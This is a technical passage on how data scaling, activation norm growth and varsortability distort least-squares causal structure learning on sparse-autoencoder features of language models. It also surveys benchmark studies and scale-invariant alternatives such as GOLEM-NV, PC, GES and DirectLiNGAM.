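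Unit-norm decoders still don't fix the units of the vectors that the SAE reconstructs. Anthropic multiplies each training dataset by one constant so that the average activation vector has length √n, where n is its number of coordinates. If each layer has its own SAE, each layer gets its own constant. Suppose that feature A has variance 1 in a layer where the average vector has length 10, and feature B has variance 25 in a later layer where the average length is 100. Before scaling, A has the lower variance, so least squares gives A → B. Dividing each layer's activations by their average length, and ignoring the factor of √n that both layers share, gives variances of 0.01 and 0.0025, which reverses the arrow.

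The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends recording the decoder norms and the input normalisation when comparing SAEs. It also warns that a one-unit intervention may not be equally strong in two SAEs.

### What scale does measure

Activation scale is only partly arbitrary. Attention and MLP blocks add their outputs to the same residual stream, so the lengths of those outputs are in common units. The stream also passes from layer to layer by addition, so it can't be rescaled at one layer alone. An engineer could multiply everything that enters the stream by one constant, and the normalisation before each block would remove that constant. But this rescaling would multiply all the variances by the same number, so their order would not change.

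*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses these common units to compare layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's contribution relative to the length of the stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs whose decoder vectors have length 1, so a feature's activation is the length of its contribution to the reconstruction. If the SAEs use the same units as the model, a feature whose activation has ten times the standard deviation of another's moves the reconstructed vector ten times as far.

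How far a feature moves the vector is a poor guide to its effect downstream. Most current language models normalise the stream before each block. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the next block's computation therefore depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length, and that one coordinate can grow very large without much effect. Anthropic reports a preliminary experiment on a four-layer transformer in which researchers removed or doubled active SAE features and compared the damage with that from other changes of the same length. Changing the features generally had a larger effect.

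Even a perfect measure of a feature's importance would not show which other features it affects. A feature in layer 3 can contribute a lot to the residual stream without affecting a particular feature in layer 9.

### Norm growth with depth

The residual stream vector usually gets longer as it passes through a network. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason. If each layer adds an independent random vector with squared length 1, the expected squared length after L layers is L. To overwrite what is already there, a later layer must then add a vector of length about √L, so the layers' contributions tend to grow too.

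Measured growth is often faster than this. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the norm in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL rises by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Uncorrelated contributions of the observed size would produce much less growth, so the blocks' outputs must partly align with what the stream already contains. Their favoured explanation is that each block receives only a normalised stream, which makes old information hard to cancel exactly but easy to overshadow by adding something larger.

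The amount of growth varies between models. Over the layers it analyses, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Heimersheim and Turner also found that the norm falls over part of the network in some models from the research group EleutherAI. Even in GPT-2 XL, the special token at the start of a prompt follows a different pattern, and its norm grows very rapidly at first.

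Much of this variation comes from the model's design. Pre-LN models normalise the input to each block but not its output, and *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their output variance grows exponentially with depth. Peri-LN models also normalise the output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that in Peri-LN models the variance of each coordinate over the dataset grows at most quadratically with depth, while Pre-LN has no such bound. The design introduced in *LayerRoPE* (2026) turned out to amplify variance growth. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-LN model, it produced 4 times the final variance of the ordinary version and 14 times that of a design meant to suppress growth.

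A large norm does not imply a large variance. A coordinate that has the same huge value on every input adds a lot to the norm but nothing to the variance over inputs, which is what a structure-learning algorithm uses. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the very large activations found in many transformers have roughly the same value on every input. Norm growth is therefore a reason to check whether the variances of the recorded units rise with depth, but it does not show that they do.

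Where activation variances rise with depth, a least-squares graph will have mostly forward arrows whether or not the earlier units affect the later ones. Suppose a feature in layer 3 and another in layer 9 both respond to the word "bank", and the later one has the larger variance. Least squares draws an arrow from the first to the second even if ablating the first has no effect on the second. The arrow's correct direction adds no information either, because the architecture already determines which layer comes first.

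Variance order can also happen to match the order of computation within a layer. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) measured output variance in models with 16 and 32 layers and found that it grows faster with depth for MLP blocks than for attention blocks. The attention block runs first in a standard layer, so sorting by variance would put the two blocks in the right order where the MLP outputs have the larger variance. However, the variance of the block outputs grew only moderately compared with that of the accumulated residual stream, so a table of block outputs might show a much weaker trend than a table of residual-stream values from the same model.

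*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) examined how seven language models represent short and long time horizons. One of its measures, which scales with activation variance, climbed above a million near the output, which looked like a sudden transition in the computation. A scale-free measure peaked in the middle of the network and then declined. The study concludes that the apparent transition was an artefact of the growing activation norm.

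### Residual variance without random noise

Because the input determines every activation, the residual from regressing one activation on others contains only the effects of causes missing from the table and nonlinearity that a weighted sum cannot fit. In the two-unit network, v acts as noise in h₂, but in a real model it would be computed from the same input as u. Suppose u and v have a correlation of 0.5 because both respond to question marks. Regressing h₂ on h₁ then gives a slope of 1.3, although raising h₁ by 1 raises h₂ by only 0.8. If the weight between the units were zero, and h₂ had its own bias to keep it positive, the slope would still be 0.5. The algorithm would then put an edge between h₁ and h₂ even though intervening on h₁ would not change h₂, and rescaling the units would not reveal the mistake.

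Curvature can leave a residual even when no cause is missing. Let A be the total input to a ReLU unit, with mean 0 and variance 1 and a Gaussian distribution, and let B be the unit's output. Then

B = ReLU(A) = A/2 + |A|/2

The best straight-line fit of B on A has a slope of ½. Its residual is |A|/2 minus the average of |A|/2, with a variance of about 0.09. The residual is uncorrelated with A, as in any least-squares fit with an intercept, but A determines it completely. The example also produces a wrong arrow without any rescaling. The ReLU cuts off the negative half of the distribution, so B has a variance of only 0.34, compared with 1 for A, and B → A has the lower least-squares loss.

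It is less clear how nonlinear the relations between SAE features are in practice. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* reports a test on two features in adjacent layers. Multiplying the earlier feature by a range of factors produced an almost linear response in the later one, with a single discontinuity. This result is encouraging for linear models, but it comes from only one pair of features in one prompt.

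Some relations in a network are exact, with no residual error. Let X be a coordinate of the residual stream before a block, A the block's output at that coordinate, and S = X + A the value afterwards. Given X, A and S differ by a known constant, so they have the same remaining variance. The rule for swapping neighbours in an ordering then gives a difference of zero, and least squares without a penalty gives the same score whether A is taken to produce S or S to produce A. Multiplying the recorded values of A by 0.9 makes the correct order score better, while multiplying them by 1.1 makes the wrong order score better.

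These cases leave little reason to expect equal noise variances in a table of activations. A unit's residual variance depends on which of its causes the researcher recorded, and recording another cause can reduce it. The equal-variance assumption could therefore hold for one selection of units and fail for another from the same network on the same inputs.

### Edges between features in the same layer

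Layer order gives the correct direction for edges between layers, but edges within a layer may have no correct direction. An SAE computes every feature from the same vector h, using that feature's own row of encoder weights (its encoder vector), and no feature is an input to another. If a researcher changes z_i and lets the computation continue, the reconstructed vector and later layers may change, but the other features at that layer and position keep their values. By the interventional definition of mechanism, no arrow between these features is correct in either direction. SAEs that keep only the k largest activations are a partial exception because a strong feature can exclude a weaker one, but this happens in the encoder, not in the language model.

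Averaging features over the tokens of a sentence does not create causal connections between features in the same layer. Attention can carry information from one token position to another, but only into a later layer. A layer-6 feature on the third word therefore cannot affect a layer-6 feature on the tenth word during the same forward pass.

Methods that follow the order of computation leave out edges between units at the same location. Yin and colleagues fix the weights of these edges to zero before fitting the regression. In *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, every edge runs from an ablated feature to a feature in the next layer's SAE. A general DAG learner of the kind used for Causal Concept Graphs can draw an edge between any two correlated features unless the analyst adds such a restriction.

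An edge of this kind can still help a researcher find groups of related features, but its direction does not correspond to anything in the forward pass. Two features can be correlated because the same earlier component drives both, or because their concepts tend to occur together in the text. A feature for French text and one for accented letters would probably be correlated this way. The correlation may also come from the SAE, because if two encoder vectors point in similar directions, moving h along one of them tends to activate both features.

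The direction of an edge between two features in the same layer can become meaningful when the model generates text. One feature may influence which word the model produces, and that word becomes part of the input for later steps, where it can activate the other feature. A researcher could test this by changing the first feature at an early step, letting the model continue writing, and checking whether the second feature changes later. Averaging each feature over the whole text discards the timing information needed to support such a claim. The two features may also influence each other over successive steps, which a DAG without time labels cannot represent.

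## Simulations that rescale the data

In a simulation, researchers choose the true graph, so they can measure an algorithm's accuracy. If they change only the units of the data and run the algorithm again, they can see how much that accuracy depended on scale. Reisach and colleagues ran the most influential experiment of this kind. They found that sorting the variables by variance came close to recovering the causal order in the simulations researchers commonly used to test DAG learners.

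### Varsortability

To measure this pattern they introduced varsortability, the share of directed paths in the true graph that run from a variable with a lower variance to one with a higher variance. A tie counts as one half. At a value of 1, sorting by variance gives a correct causal order. At 0 it gives the reverse, and 0.5 is chance level. One of their examples is a chain of three variables:

A = N_A
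B = A + N_B
C = √(2/3) B + N_C

with noise variances of 4, 2 and 1. The variances of A, B and C are then 4, 6 and 5. The paths from A to B and from A to C run upward and the path from B to C runs downward, so varsortability is 2/3. Doubling the recorded values of C would raise it to 1, and halving them would lower it to 1/3, although the graph stays the same.

Simulated data tend to have high varsortability because variance accumulates along causal paths. For an arrow A → B with weight w, and no other parents of B, the variance of B is w² times the variance of A plus B's own noise variance. Benchmarks usually draw the size of each weight uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and choose its sign at random, so w² averages 1.75. In two thirds of draws, |w| is greater than 1, and in those draws B always has more variance than A. If the noise standard deviations also lie between 0.5 and 2 and A has no parents,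 the probability that B has the larger variance is above 0.93.

Variance can still rise along a causal chain when the effects are weak. In a chain where every weight is 0.5 and every noise variance is 1, the variances are 1, 1.25, 1.31 and so on, rising towards a limit of 1.33. Contributions that reach a variable along different paths could cancel, but this is unlikely when the simulation draws each weight independently. Reisach and colleagues measured an average varsortability between 0.97 and 1.00 in linear graphs with 50 variables, and between 0.71 and 0.97 in nonlinear graphs with 20.

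### Raw against standardised data

The main experiment used random graphs with 10, 30 and 50 variables, 1,000 samples per dataset and 10 repetitions of each setting. Some graphs had edges placed evenly at random, and others had a few highly connected variables. The noise was Gaussian, exponential or Gumbel. The experiment ran every algorithm on each dataset twice, once in raw units and once standardised. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the raw data. Standardising sets all variances to 1, which makes varsortability 0.5 by definition.

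Sortnregress is a deliberately simple baseline. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on all those before it, using a sparse regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Standardised variables all have the same variance, so on standardised data the method amounts to regression in a random order.

On raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM on both structural Hamming distance (SHD) and structural intervention distance (SID). After standardisation, NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and a greedy search using the same squared-error score all did far worse. These methods had performed well on raw data even when it was Gaussian with unequal noise variances, a setting where only the Markov equivalence class is guaranteed to be identifiable. On standardised data, NOTEARS and GOLEM failed to recover even that class, although standardising preserves every correlation and therefore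 the information needed to identify it.

The threshold for deleting weak edges does not explain the collapse. Standardising changes the size of the weights, so a fixed threshold of 0.3 could remove true edges. But the pattern was nearly the same with thresholds orders of magnitude apart, and with the threshold that gave each dataset its best SHD.

In graphs with 10 variables, sorting by variance in sortnregress did significantly better than a random order when varsortability was above 0.66, and significantly worse when it was below 0.33. Between those values there was no significant difference.

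Later simulations gave similar results. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) finds very high varsortability in raw simulated data and suggests that this is why DAGMA does better on raw data than on standardised data. *Composable Causality* (2026) finds the same pattern in a benchmark of simulated time series, where varsortability averaged 0.93. Sorting by variance reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false and missed edges, where 1 is perfect) of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series. Methods that do not depend on scale gained nothing from the pattern.

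Real data may not have high varsortability. Reisach and colleagues also tested a standard dataset of protein signalling in human immune cells, with 853 observations of 11 proteins and an accepted graph of 17 edges. Its varsortability was 0.57, close to chance. Most algorithms did about as well as regression in a random order or a graph with no edges, so they had little accuracy to lose, and standardising had only small, inconsistent effects.

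### Rescaling one variable at a time

Kaiser and Sipos reached the same conclusion from one small example. They simulated 1,000 samples from a linear model of four variables, X₀ to X₃, with uniform noise. An L1 penalty also depends on units, so they set it to zero to isolate the effect of the squared error. NOTEARS came close to the true weights on the raw data, where the standard deviations were 0.86, 1.56, 1.07 and 0.76, but it reversed the edge from X₀ to X₁ on the standardised data. LiNGAM, which relies on non-Gaussian noise, found the correct graph both times.

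They also moved the data from raw to standardised units in steps. The first steps left the graph correct, but later ones reversed some edges. When they multiplied X₃ alone by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it changed from a source of arrows into a target.

### The path of the optimiser

The two-variable rule for least squares already predicts these reversals, because it identifies the graph with the lowest score. Reisach and colleagues also explain how a gradient-based optimiser reaches that graph. Their explanation extends to algorithms whose score does not favour low-variance causes.

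Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = X + N, where N is independent of X and also has variance 1. Y then has variance 2, and its covariance with X is 1. NOTEARS starts with both weights at zero, where the gradient depends only on the covariance and is therefore the same for X → Y and Y → X. If the size of the first step is chosen to minimise the total squared error, both weights become 2/3. The best weight is 1 for X → Y and 0.5 for Y → X, so the next step raises the first weight and lowers the second. As the penalty on loops grows, the optimiser has to remove one of the arrows. It keeps X → Y because removing that arrow would increase the error more than removing Y → X.

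GOLEM-NV, a version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances, starts with a different gradient, which divides the push on each arrow by the variance of the variable it points to. In the same example, the wrong arrow, Y → X, gets a push twice as large as the right one. Reisach and colleagues therefore predicted that GOLEM-NV would perform better once the data were standardised, and it did.

They conjecture that these first gradient steps largely determine the final graph, and they call their supporting arguments preliminary. Kaiser and Sipos observed that the first round of NOTEARS mostly settles the directions, which is consistent with the conjecture, but one round contains many gradient steps. The conjecture is not needed to explain the collapse for NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV. The greedy search also collapsed, although it takes no gradient steps, which suggests that the score itself is responsible.

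### Is varsortability the right explanation?

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, accept that standardising ruins the results but dispute the reason. In their main counterexample, as in the earlier model with variances of 4, 7 and 10.5, sorting by variance gives the true order but least squares does not. Varsortability is 1, but reversing one of the true graph's three arrows lowers the summed residual variance from 2.00 to 1.92. In 100 simulations with a million samples each, NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and an exhaustive search all returned the wrong graph. Ng and colleagues call that graph completely incorrect, which is too strong, since two of its three arrows are right.

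They also prove that such cases don't require exact tuning. For three or more variables, the parameters that give a varsortability of 1 and a wrong least-squares graph fill a region of non-zero volume. The proof does not give the region's size or how often a typical benchmark would fall inside it.

Least squares can also favour the true graph when varsortability is low. In the chain with variances 4, 6 and 5, varsortability is only 2/3, but the true graph has the lowest score, 7.0 against 7.2 for the nearest alternative ordering. Least squares succeeds because it compares the variance left in B and C after regression on A, which is 2 for B and 2.33 for C. Ng and colleagues prove more generally that varsortability in a chain of d variables can be as low as 2/d, or 0.2 with ten variables, while least squares still favours the true graph.

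Their alternative explanation is the noise ratio, the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. Loh and Bühlmann's guarantee holds only if this ratio is close to 1. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and about 100 edges, standardising data with equal noise variances raised the ratio from 1 to an average of about 2,079. When the researchers increased the ratio directly, without standardising, NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV became less accurate even with a million samples. In graphs with 15 variables, exact and greedy searches with the least-squares score also got worse, so poor optimisation cannot be the whole cause.

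The noise ratio is also an incomplete explanation, because that guarantee's condition is stricter than necessary. In Reisach and colleagues' simulations with unequal noise variances, those variances could differ by a factor of up to 16, and least-squares methods still did very well on the raw data. Rising variances help explain that success. The two accounts are compatible, because in typical simulations the raw variances are a good proxy for the remaining variances that least squares compares, though not in the counterexamples.

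Ng and colleagues' second objection concerns GOLEM-NV. On graphs with 50 variables, about 50 edges and a varsortability of 0.97, it had an average SHD of 120 when started from zero weights. An empty graph would have scored 50. PC scored 1.6, and FGES, a greedy search over equivalence classes, scored 0.6. High varsortability clearly did not help GOLEM-NV, but Reisach and colleagues had not predicted that it would. Their explanation, which is based on gradients, implies that GOLEM-NV starts out in the wrong direction.

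Starting GOLEM-NV from the FGES solution made it nearly as accurate as FGES, whether or not the data were standardised. Ng and colleagues conclude that the score for unequal variances is non-convex, with many poor local minima, and that the result depends on where the optimiser starts. They also tried the same score in NOTEARS, DAGMA and two other optimisers, and none came close to the accuracy of PC or FGES. Replacing least squares with a score that does not depend on units therefore does not guarantee a good graph.

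Reisach and colleagues' practical finding still holds. Much of the benchmark accuracy of least-squares learners came from the data's original units, and a baseline that only sorts variables by variance and regresses could match it. Ng and colleagues are right, though, that varsortability is neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct least-squares graph.

### Choosing the wrong graph in advance

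Standardising is only one way to rescale data. In *Learning Large DAGs Is Harder Than You Think*, Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2024) asked whether rescaling could make an algorithm return a wrong graph they had chosen in advance. They prove that if the variances fall along a linear chain, the fully reversed chain has a lower squared error than the true one. More generally, if all the arrows in one graph of a Markov equivalence class run from lower to higher variance, that graph has the lowest squared error in the class.

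Rescaling can also create edges. Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z, all three variances are 1, and neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. The true chain has a squared error of 1.72, lower than the 1.81 of a graph with X → Y ← Z and an extra arrow X → Z. If we double the recorded values of Y, the chain's error rises to 2.80 and the other graph's to only 2.47. Least squares then picks the other graph, which reverses Y → Z and adds a false arrow X → Z with a weight of 0.64, too strong for the usual threshold to remove. This graph implies different conditional independences from the true chain, whereas a fully reversed chain would imply the same ones. Seng and colleagues prove a version of this result for longer chains.

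They generated data from chains, forks and colliders with up to 10 variables, then rescaled the variables to favour a chosen structure. NOTEARS and two nonlinear learners, DAG-GNN and GraN-DAG, returned the chosen structure in every case. Rescaling one variable was often enough. In a chain of ten variables, multiplying the sixth by 12 turned it into a collider in the learned graph. Rescaling part of a larger random graph changed that part as planned, but often changed edges elsewhere too.

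Seng and colleagues extend their conclusion too broadly, to log-likelihood scores in general, including the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which subtracts a penalty for each parameter. The conclusion holds when a Gaussian likelihood fixes all the noise variances at the same value, but not when it estimates each one separately, because rescaling then shifts every graph's score by the same amount. This may be why their results were less consistent for GES, a greedy search that usually uses BIC. In random graphs, rescaling changed the independences implied by GES's output only about 20% of the time.

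### Scale compared with other violated assumptions

Real data violate many assumptions at once, so it matters how serious a problem scale is compared with the others. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) compared 12 algorithms under eight violations, in more than 70,000 runs on over 2,400 simulated datasets. The violations were hidden common causes, measurement error, dependence between successive samples, noise that differs between groups of samples, cancelling effects, missing data, the wrong type of function (linear or nonlinear) and standardisation, which they call scale variation. They conclude that differentiable methods, which use continuous optimisation, are robust to all of these violations except standardisation.

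The table gives their average results for linear data with 10 variables. The true graphs have 20 edges, so an empty graph would have an SHD of 20.

| Method | SHD, raw | SHD, standardised | SID, raw | SID, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 18.0 | 1.8 | 60.5 |
| GOLEM-EV | 1.4 | 17.5 | 0.4 | 64.4 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 | 58.7 |
| sortnregress | 11.2 | 30.7 | 8.4 | 54.5 |
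| PC | 12.4 | 12.4 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| GES | 13.8 | 13.8 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Random graph | 25.6 | 26.7 | 57.9 | 64.0 |

After standardisation, the three differentiable methods are barely better than an empty graph on SHD and about as bad as a random one on SID. PC and GES don't change, although their scores are somewhat inflated because Yi and colleagues counted undirected edges as correctly directed. Sortnregress matched NOTEARS on raw data in Reisach and colleagues' experiment, but not in this one. Here it recovered the causal order fairly well, as its low SID indicates, but returned many more wrong edges than NOTEARS. All noise variances were equal in this experiment, the case in which least squares has its strongest guarantee.

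Hidden common causes raised the SHD of NOTEARS from 1.5 to 8.5, and measurement error raised it to 12.5. Yi and colleagues call the methods robust only in the sense that they still did as well as the alternatives or better. Even this claim is doubtful for linear methods on nonlinear data, where NOTEARS scored 19.0, about as bad as after standardisation, while PC scored 17.1 and GES 16.2.

Seven of the eight tests kept the simulation's original units, so variance could still indicate much of the causal order. With measurement error, sortnregress had an SID of 11.4 and NOTEARS had 19.6; with dependent samples, they had 16.5 and 27.5. Good results under these violations may therefore not carry over to data whose units are arbitrary.

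For nonlinear data, the effect of standardising depends on the functions that generate the data. Yi and colleagues tested NOTEARS-MLP, which replaces each linear equation with a small neural network, on smooth random functions drawn from a Gaussian process. Standardising raised its SHD from 12.4 to 16.1 and DAGMA's from 13.5 to 15.7, while GraN-DAG's fell from 12.7 to 10.0. In larger graphs, GraN-DAG got slightly worse. Standardising did more harm when the true functions were neural networks with one hidden layer, where NOTEARS-MLP's SHD rose from 8.1 to 18.2 and its SID from 22 to 61. CAM, an older method that adds up a separate nonlinear effect for each parent, had an SHD of 12.4 before and after standardising.

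### From simulated variables to activations

The dependence on units comes from the algorithms, so it affects activations as much as simulated variables. An interpretability researcher can test for it without knowing the true graph. Seng and colleagues did this by running each algorithm on the protein data, rescaling part of the dataset to favour a different structure, and running the algorithm again. Every algorithm except GES produced the structure they had aimed for. The same test on a table of activations would identify arrows that depend on the choice of units, though an arrow that remained after rescaling could still be false.

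Simulations cannot show whether activation variances follow the order of computation. The argument that variance accumulates assumes that weights are drawn independently, but training adjusts a network's weights together, and normalisation layers keep rescaling the signal. *Moment Matters* (2026) finds that variance order becomes a less reliable guide to causal order when the size of a variable's noise depends on its parents. This dependence is likely in a network, because the "noise" is partly the error of a linear approximation, which changes with the input to the nonlinear function.

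Evidence from outside standard simulations is mixed. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) reports low varsortability for a set of graphs modelled on real-world problems. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) cites some real-world evidence of high varsortability and argues that researchers can treat it as an explicit assumption instead of an artefact to remove. Reisach and colleagues also say that if variances carry information about the causal order, algorithms should use it.

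For a neural network, researchers can check that assumption directly by using interventions to find a sample of real paths and then computing their varsortability.

Activation tables also differ from these simulations in size and distribution. The main comparisons above used at most 50 variables with continuous noise, while a single SAE layer can have tens of thousands of features that are zero on most inputs. An SHD of 1.5 on ten simulated variables is therefore weak evidence of how accurate NOTEARS would be on SAE features, even if their scale happened to favor it.

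## Methods designed not to depend on scale

Changing a variable's units does not change its correlations, its conditional independences or the shape of its distribution. Several structure-learning methods rely on these properties instead of on variances, though scale still affects some of them through a penalty or a starting point.

### A likelihood with unequal noise variances

GOLEM-NV, the version of GOLEM by Ng and colleagues that allows unequal noise variances, minimises

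½ Σ_i log ‖x_i − XW_i‖² − log|det(I − W)| + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W)

where x_i is the column of data for variable i and W_i holds the weights of the arrows into it. For a DAG the determinant term is zero, so the fit depends on the sum of the logarithms of the residual variances, or equivalently on their product. Multiplying one variable by c multiplies its residual variance by c² in every graph. That adds log c to every graph's score and leaves their ranking unchanged.

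The same property limits what the likelihood can identify. All complete orderings have the same product of residual variances, so A → B and B → A always tie. Only a penalty on edges can separate graphs that fit equally well. On the standardised collider discussed earlier, the fork has a lower likelihood because its product is 0.36, compared with 0.20 for both the true two-edge graph and the three-edge graph. An edge penalty then favours the true graph because it has fewer edges. Ng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable sparsity penalty, maximising the likelihood returns a DAG that is "quasi equivalent" to the true one, meaning that the two graphs share more than a negligible set of possible distributions. This is slightly weaker than recovering the Markov equivalence class.

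GOLEM-NV uses an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of counting the nonzero ones, so the penalty depends on the variables' units. The earlier pair with B = 0.8A + N shows this effect.

| | Weight of A → B | Weight of B → A | Product of residual variances, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.80 | 0.49 | 1 |
| A doubled | 0.40 | 0.98 | 4 |

Both directions fit equally well, so the penalty favours the one with the smaller weight. This is always the arrow from the variable with more variance to the one with less, whereas least squares favours the reverse. In the original units, GOLEM-NV's objective therefore favours the wrong arrow, B → A, but doubling A makes it favour the correct one. The final step also depends on units, because it deletes weights below a fixed threshold.

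Scale can also affect the learned graph through the optimiser. GOLEM-NV's result depends on its starting point, so Ng and colleagues originally started it from the output of GOLEM-EV. In a later critique of continuous optimisation, they show that standardising the data spoils the GOLEM-EV solution, so GOLEM-NV starts from a bad graph and ends near a bad graph too. Even with a million samples, every continuous optimiser they tried on GOLEM-NV's likelihood had an SHD above 70 on graphs with about 50 edges and a noise ratio of 16, while PC and FGES, a fast version of GES, reached about 6 and 5.

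Activations pose another problem for this likelihood, because some relations between them are exact. If a table contains a residual-stream coordinate X, a block's output A and their sum S, then a graph that makes X and A the parents of S leaves S with no residual variance. The logarithm of that variance is minus infinity, so the graph gets an infinitely good score however wrong its other edges are. A graph that makes X and S the parents of A has the same problem. Dropping one of the three variables avoids this, but the analyst has to know about the exact relation first.

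### A penalty that counts edges

Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, keep the Gaussian likelihood and replace the L1 penalty. For a weight t, theirs is

λ(|t| − t²/2δ) if |t| < δ, and λδ/2 otherwise

The penalty on each weight rises smoothly from zero and then stays flat, so it is the same for every weight larger than δ. If δ is small enough, the total penalty is proportional to the number of edges, but a gradient-based optimiser can still minimise it.

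They prove that for small enough λ and δ, and with enough data, the best-scoring graphs are exactly those that fit the distribution with the fewest edges. Under faithfulness, these graphs are the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. Standardising the data doesn't change which graphs score best, even in a finite sample. The proof requires an invertible covariance matrix, which rules out exact relations such as S = X + A.

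How small δ must be depends on the weights, and so on the units. In the original units, A → B and B → A have weights of 0.80 and 0.49, and with δ = 0.1 both cost 0.05λ. If the analyst multiplies A by 20, the weight of A → B falls to 0.04 and its cost to 0.032λ, while B → A still costs 0.05λ. The tie is broken again, this time because δ is too large for the new units. Standardising before choosing δ is a sensible precaution.

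Deng and colleagues used this score in the NOTEARS solver. Standardising the data made no difference to accuracy in graphs with 10 variables and about 20 edges, but made the results mildly worse in graphs with 50 variables, even though the best graphs are the same under the theorem. They attribute this decline to the difficulty of finding the global optimum in larger graphs. On a fork with only three variables, most of 100,000 random starting points led to a solution close to the best one. SAE tables have thousands of variables, so an invariant score would not guarantee an invariant result there.

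### Differentiable methods from 2025 and 2026

Zhu, Zhou and Slonim (2026), in *Smoothing the Landscape*, address varsortability by changing the data instead of the score. Their DDCD-Smooth uses a small neural network to squeeze each variable into the range from −1 to 1, then adds random noise and learns the graph that best helps to remove it. This keeps the algorithm from using differences in variance, but adds no other information about direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for linear models, their denoising objective is equivalent to the usual squared-error loss. To identify a single graph, they assume either non-Gaussian errors or Gaussian errors with equal variances. Putting variables on a common range gives no reason to expect equal error variances, as the standardised collider showed.

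*Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) avoids variances more completely. It represents a graph as a table of edge probabilities, which have no units, and measures how well the independences implied by the graph match the results of independence tests on the data. To express "X and Y are connected" as a smooth function, it computes a lower bound on the probability that a connection exists. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding up the paths would be wrong because paths can share edges: X → Z → Y and X → Z → W → Y both disappear if X → Z is absent. To keep the tests reliable in small samples, the method conditions on at most one variable at a time, so it cannot detect an independence that appears only when two variables are held fixed. This seriously limits its use on a residual stream, where dozens of components may feed the same later unit.

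At least one algorithm that searches for a single DAG can perform well on standardised data. *Causal Discovery via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tested its method, DrBO, on standardised linear Gaussian data with 10 variables and about 20 edges. DrBO had an SHD of about 3, compared with nearly 20 for the next best method. This is a strong result for a graph of this size, but standardising simulated data leaves other clues to the causal order.

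### Independence tests and greedy search

PC and greedy equivalence search (GES) predate all of these methods. For linear Gaussian data, PC tests whether partial correlations are zero, and rescaling the variables does not affect this. GES starts with an empty graph, adds edges as long as its score improves, and then removes edges by the same rule. Its usual score, the BIC, is based on the unequal-variance likelihood, so rescaling does not change the output of GES either. Both algorithms return an equivalence class, with some edges left undirected, and assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

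Leaving edges undirected matters less in a neural network than in biology, because layer order already directs the edges between layers. For activations, the more serious problem is that PC and GES may not find the right edges, since exact relations between variables can make them miss obvious edges.

Suppose Y = 2X and Z = Y + N, so the true graph is X → Y → Z. Given X, Y is constant and adds no information about Z, so PC deletes the edge between Y and Z. Given Y, X is constant too, so PC also deletes the edge between X and Z. The resulting graph leaves Z unconnected, although Z is strongly correlated with both X and Y. The tests are correct, but faithfulness fails because the exact relation between X and Y creates an independence that the true graph does not imply.

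The residual stream contains relations of this kind. Let S = X + A as before, and let a later unit B take S as input. PC first correctly removes the edges linking X and A to B, because S accounts for their effects. It then tests whether S and B are independent given X and A. Since X and A determine S, S and B are conditionally independent, and PC deletes the one true edge into B. With real data, however, the partial correlation in this test is zero divided by zero, so the result depends on rounding error or on how the software handles the case.

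Nearly exact relations cause a similar failure. If Y equals X plus noise of variance 0.001, and Z equals Y plus noise of variance 1, the partial correlation of Y and Z given X is only about 0.03. With 1,000 samples that is about one standard error, so PC would usually delete the edge between Y and Z. A table of selected SAE features would contain fewer exact relations than a table of residual-stream sums, because it leaves out many of the causes of each feature. But an omitted cause can affect several recorded features, which violates the assumption of no hidden common causes.

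### Using non-Gaussian noise

DirectLiNGAM (Shimizu et al., 2011) can identify a single DAG without using variances. It starts from the fact that a regression residual is always uncorrelated with the predictor but not always independent of it. For example, let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + N, where N is independent of X and has the same distribution. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of ½ and leaves the residual (X − N)/2. If Y is 2 or −2, this residual must be 0, but if Y is 0, it is 1 or −1. The residual's size therefore depends on Y, which shows that Y is not the cause. Doubling the recorded values of X would not remove this dependence.

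With more variables, the algorithm regresses the others on each variable in turn and looks for one that is independent of all the resulting residuals. This variable comes first in the causal order. The algorithm subtracts its effect from the rest and repeats the search on what remains, so it finishes in as many steps as there are variables. The method can't find the order when the noise is Gaussian, because every variable passes this test: residuals are uncorrelated with the variable they were regressed on, and uncorrelated Gaussian variables are also independent.

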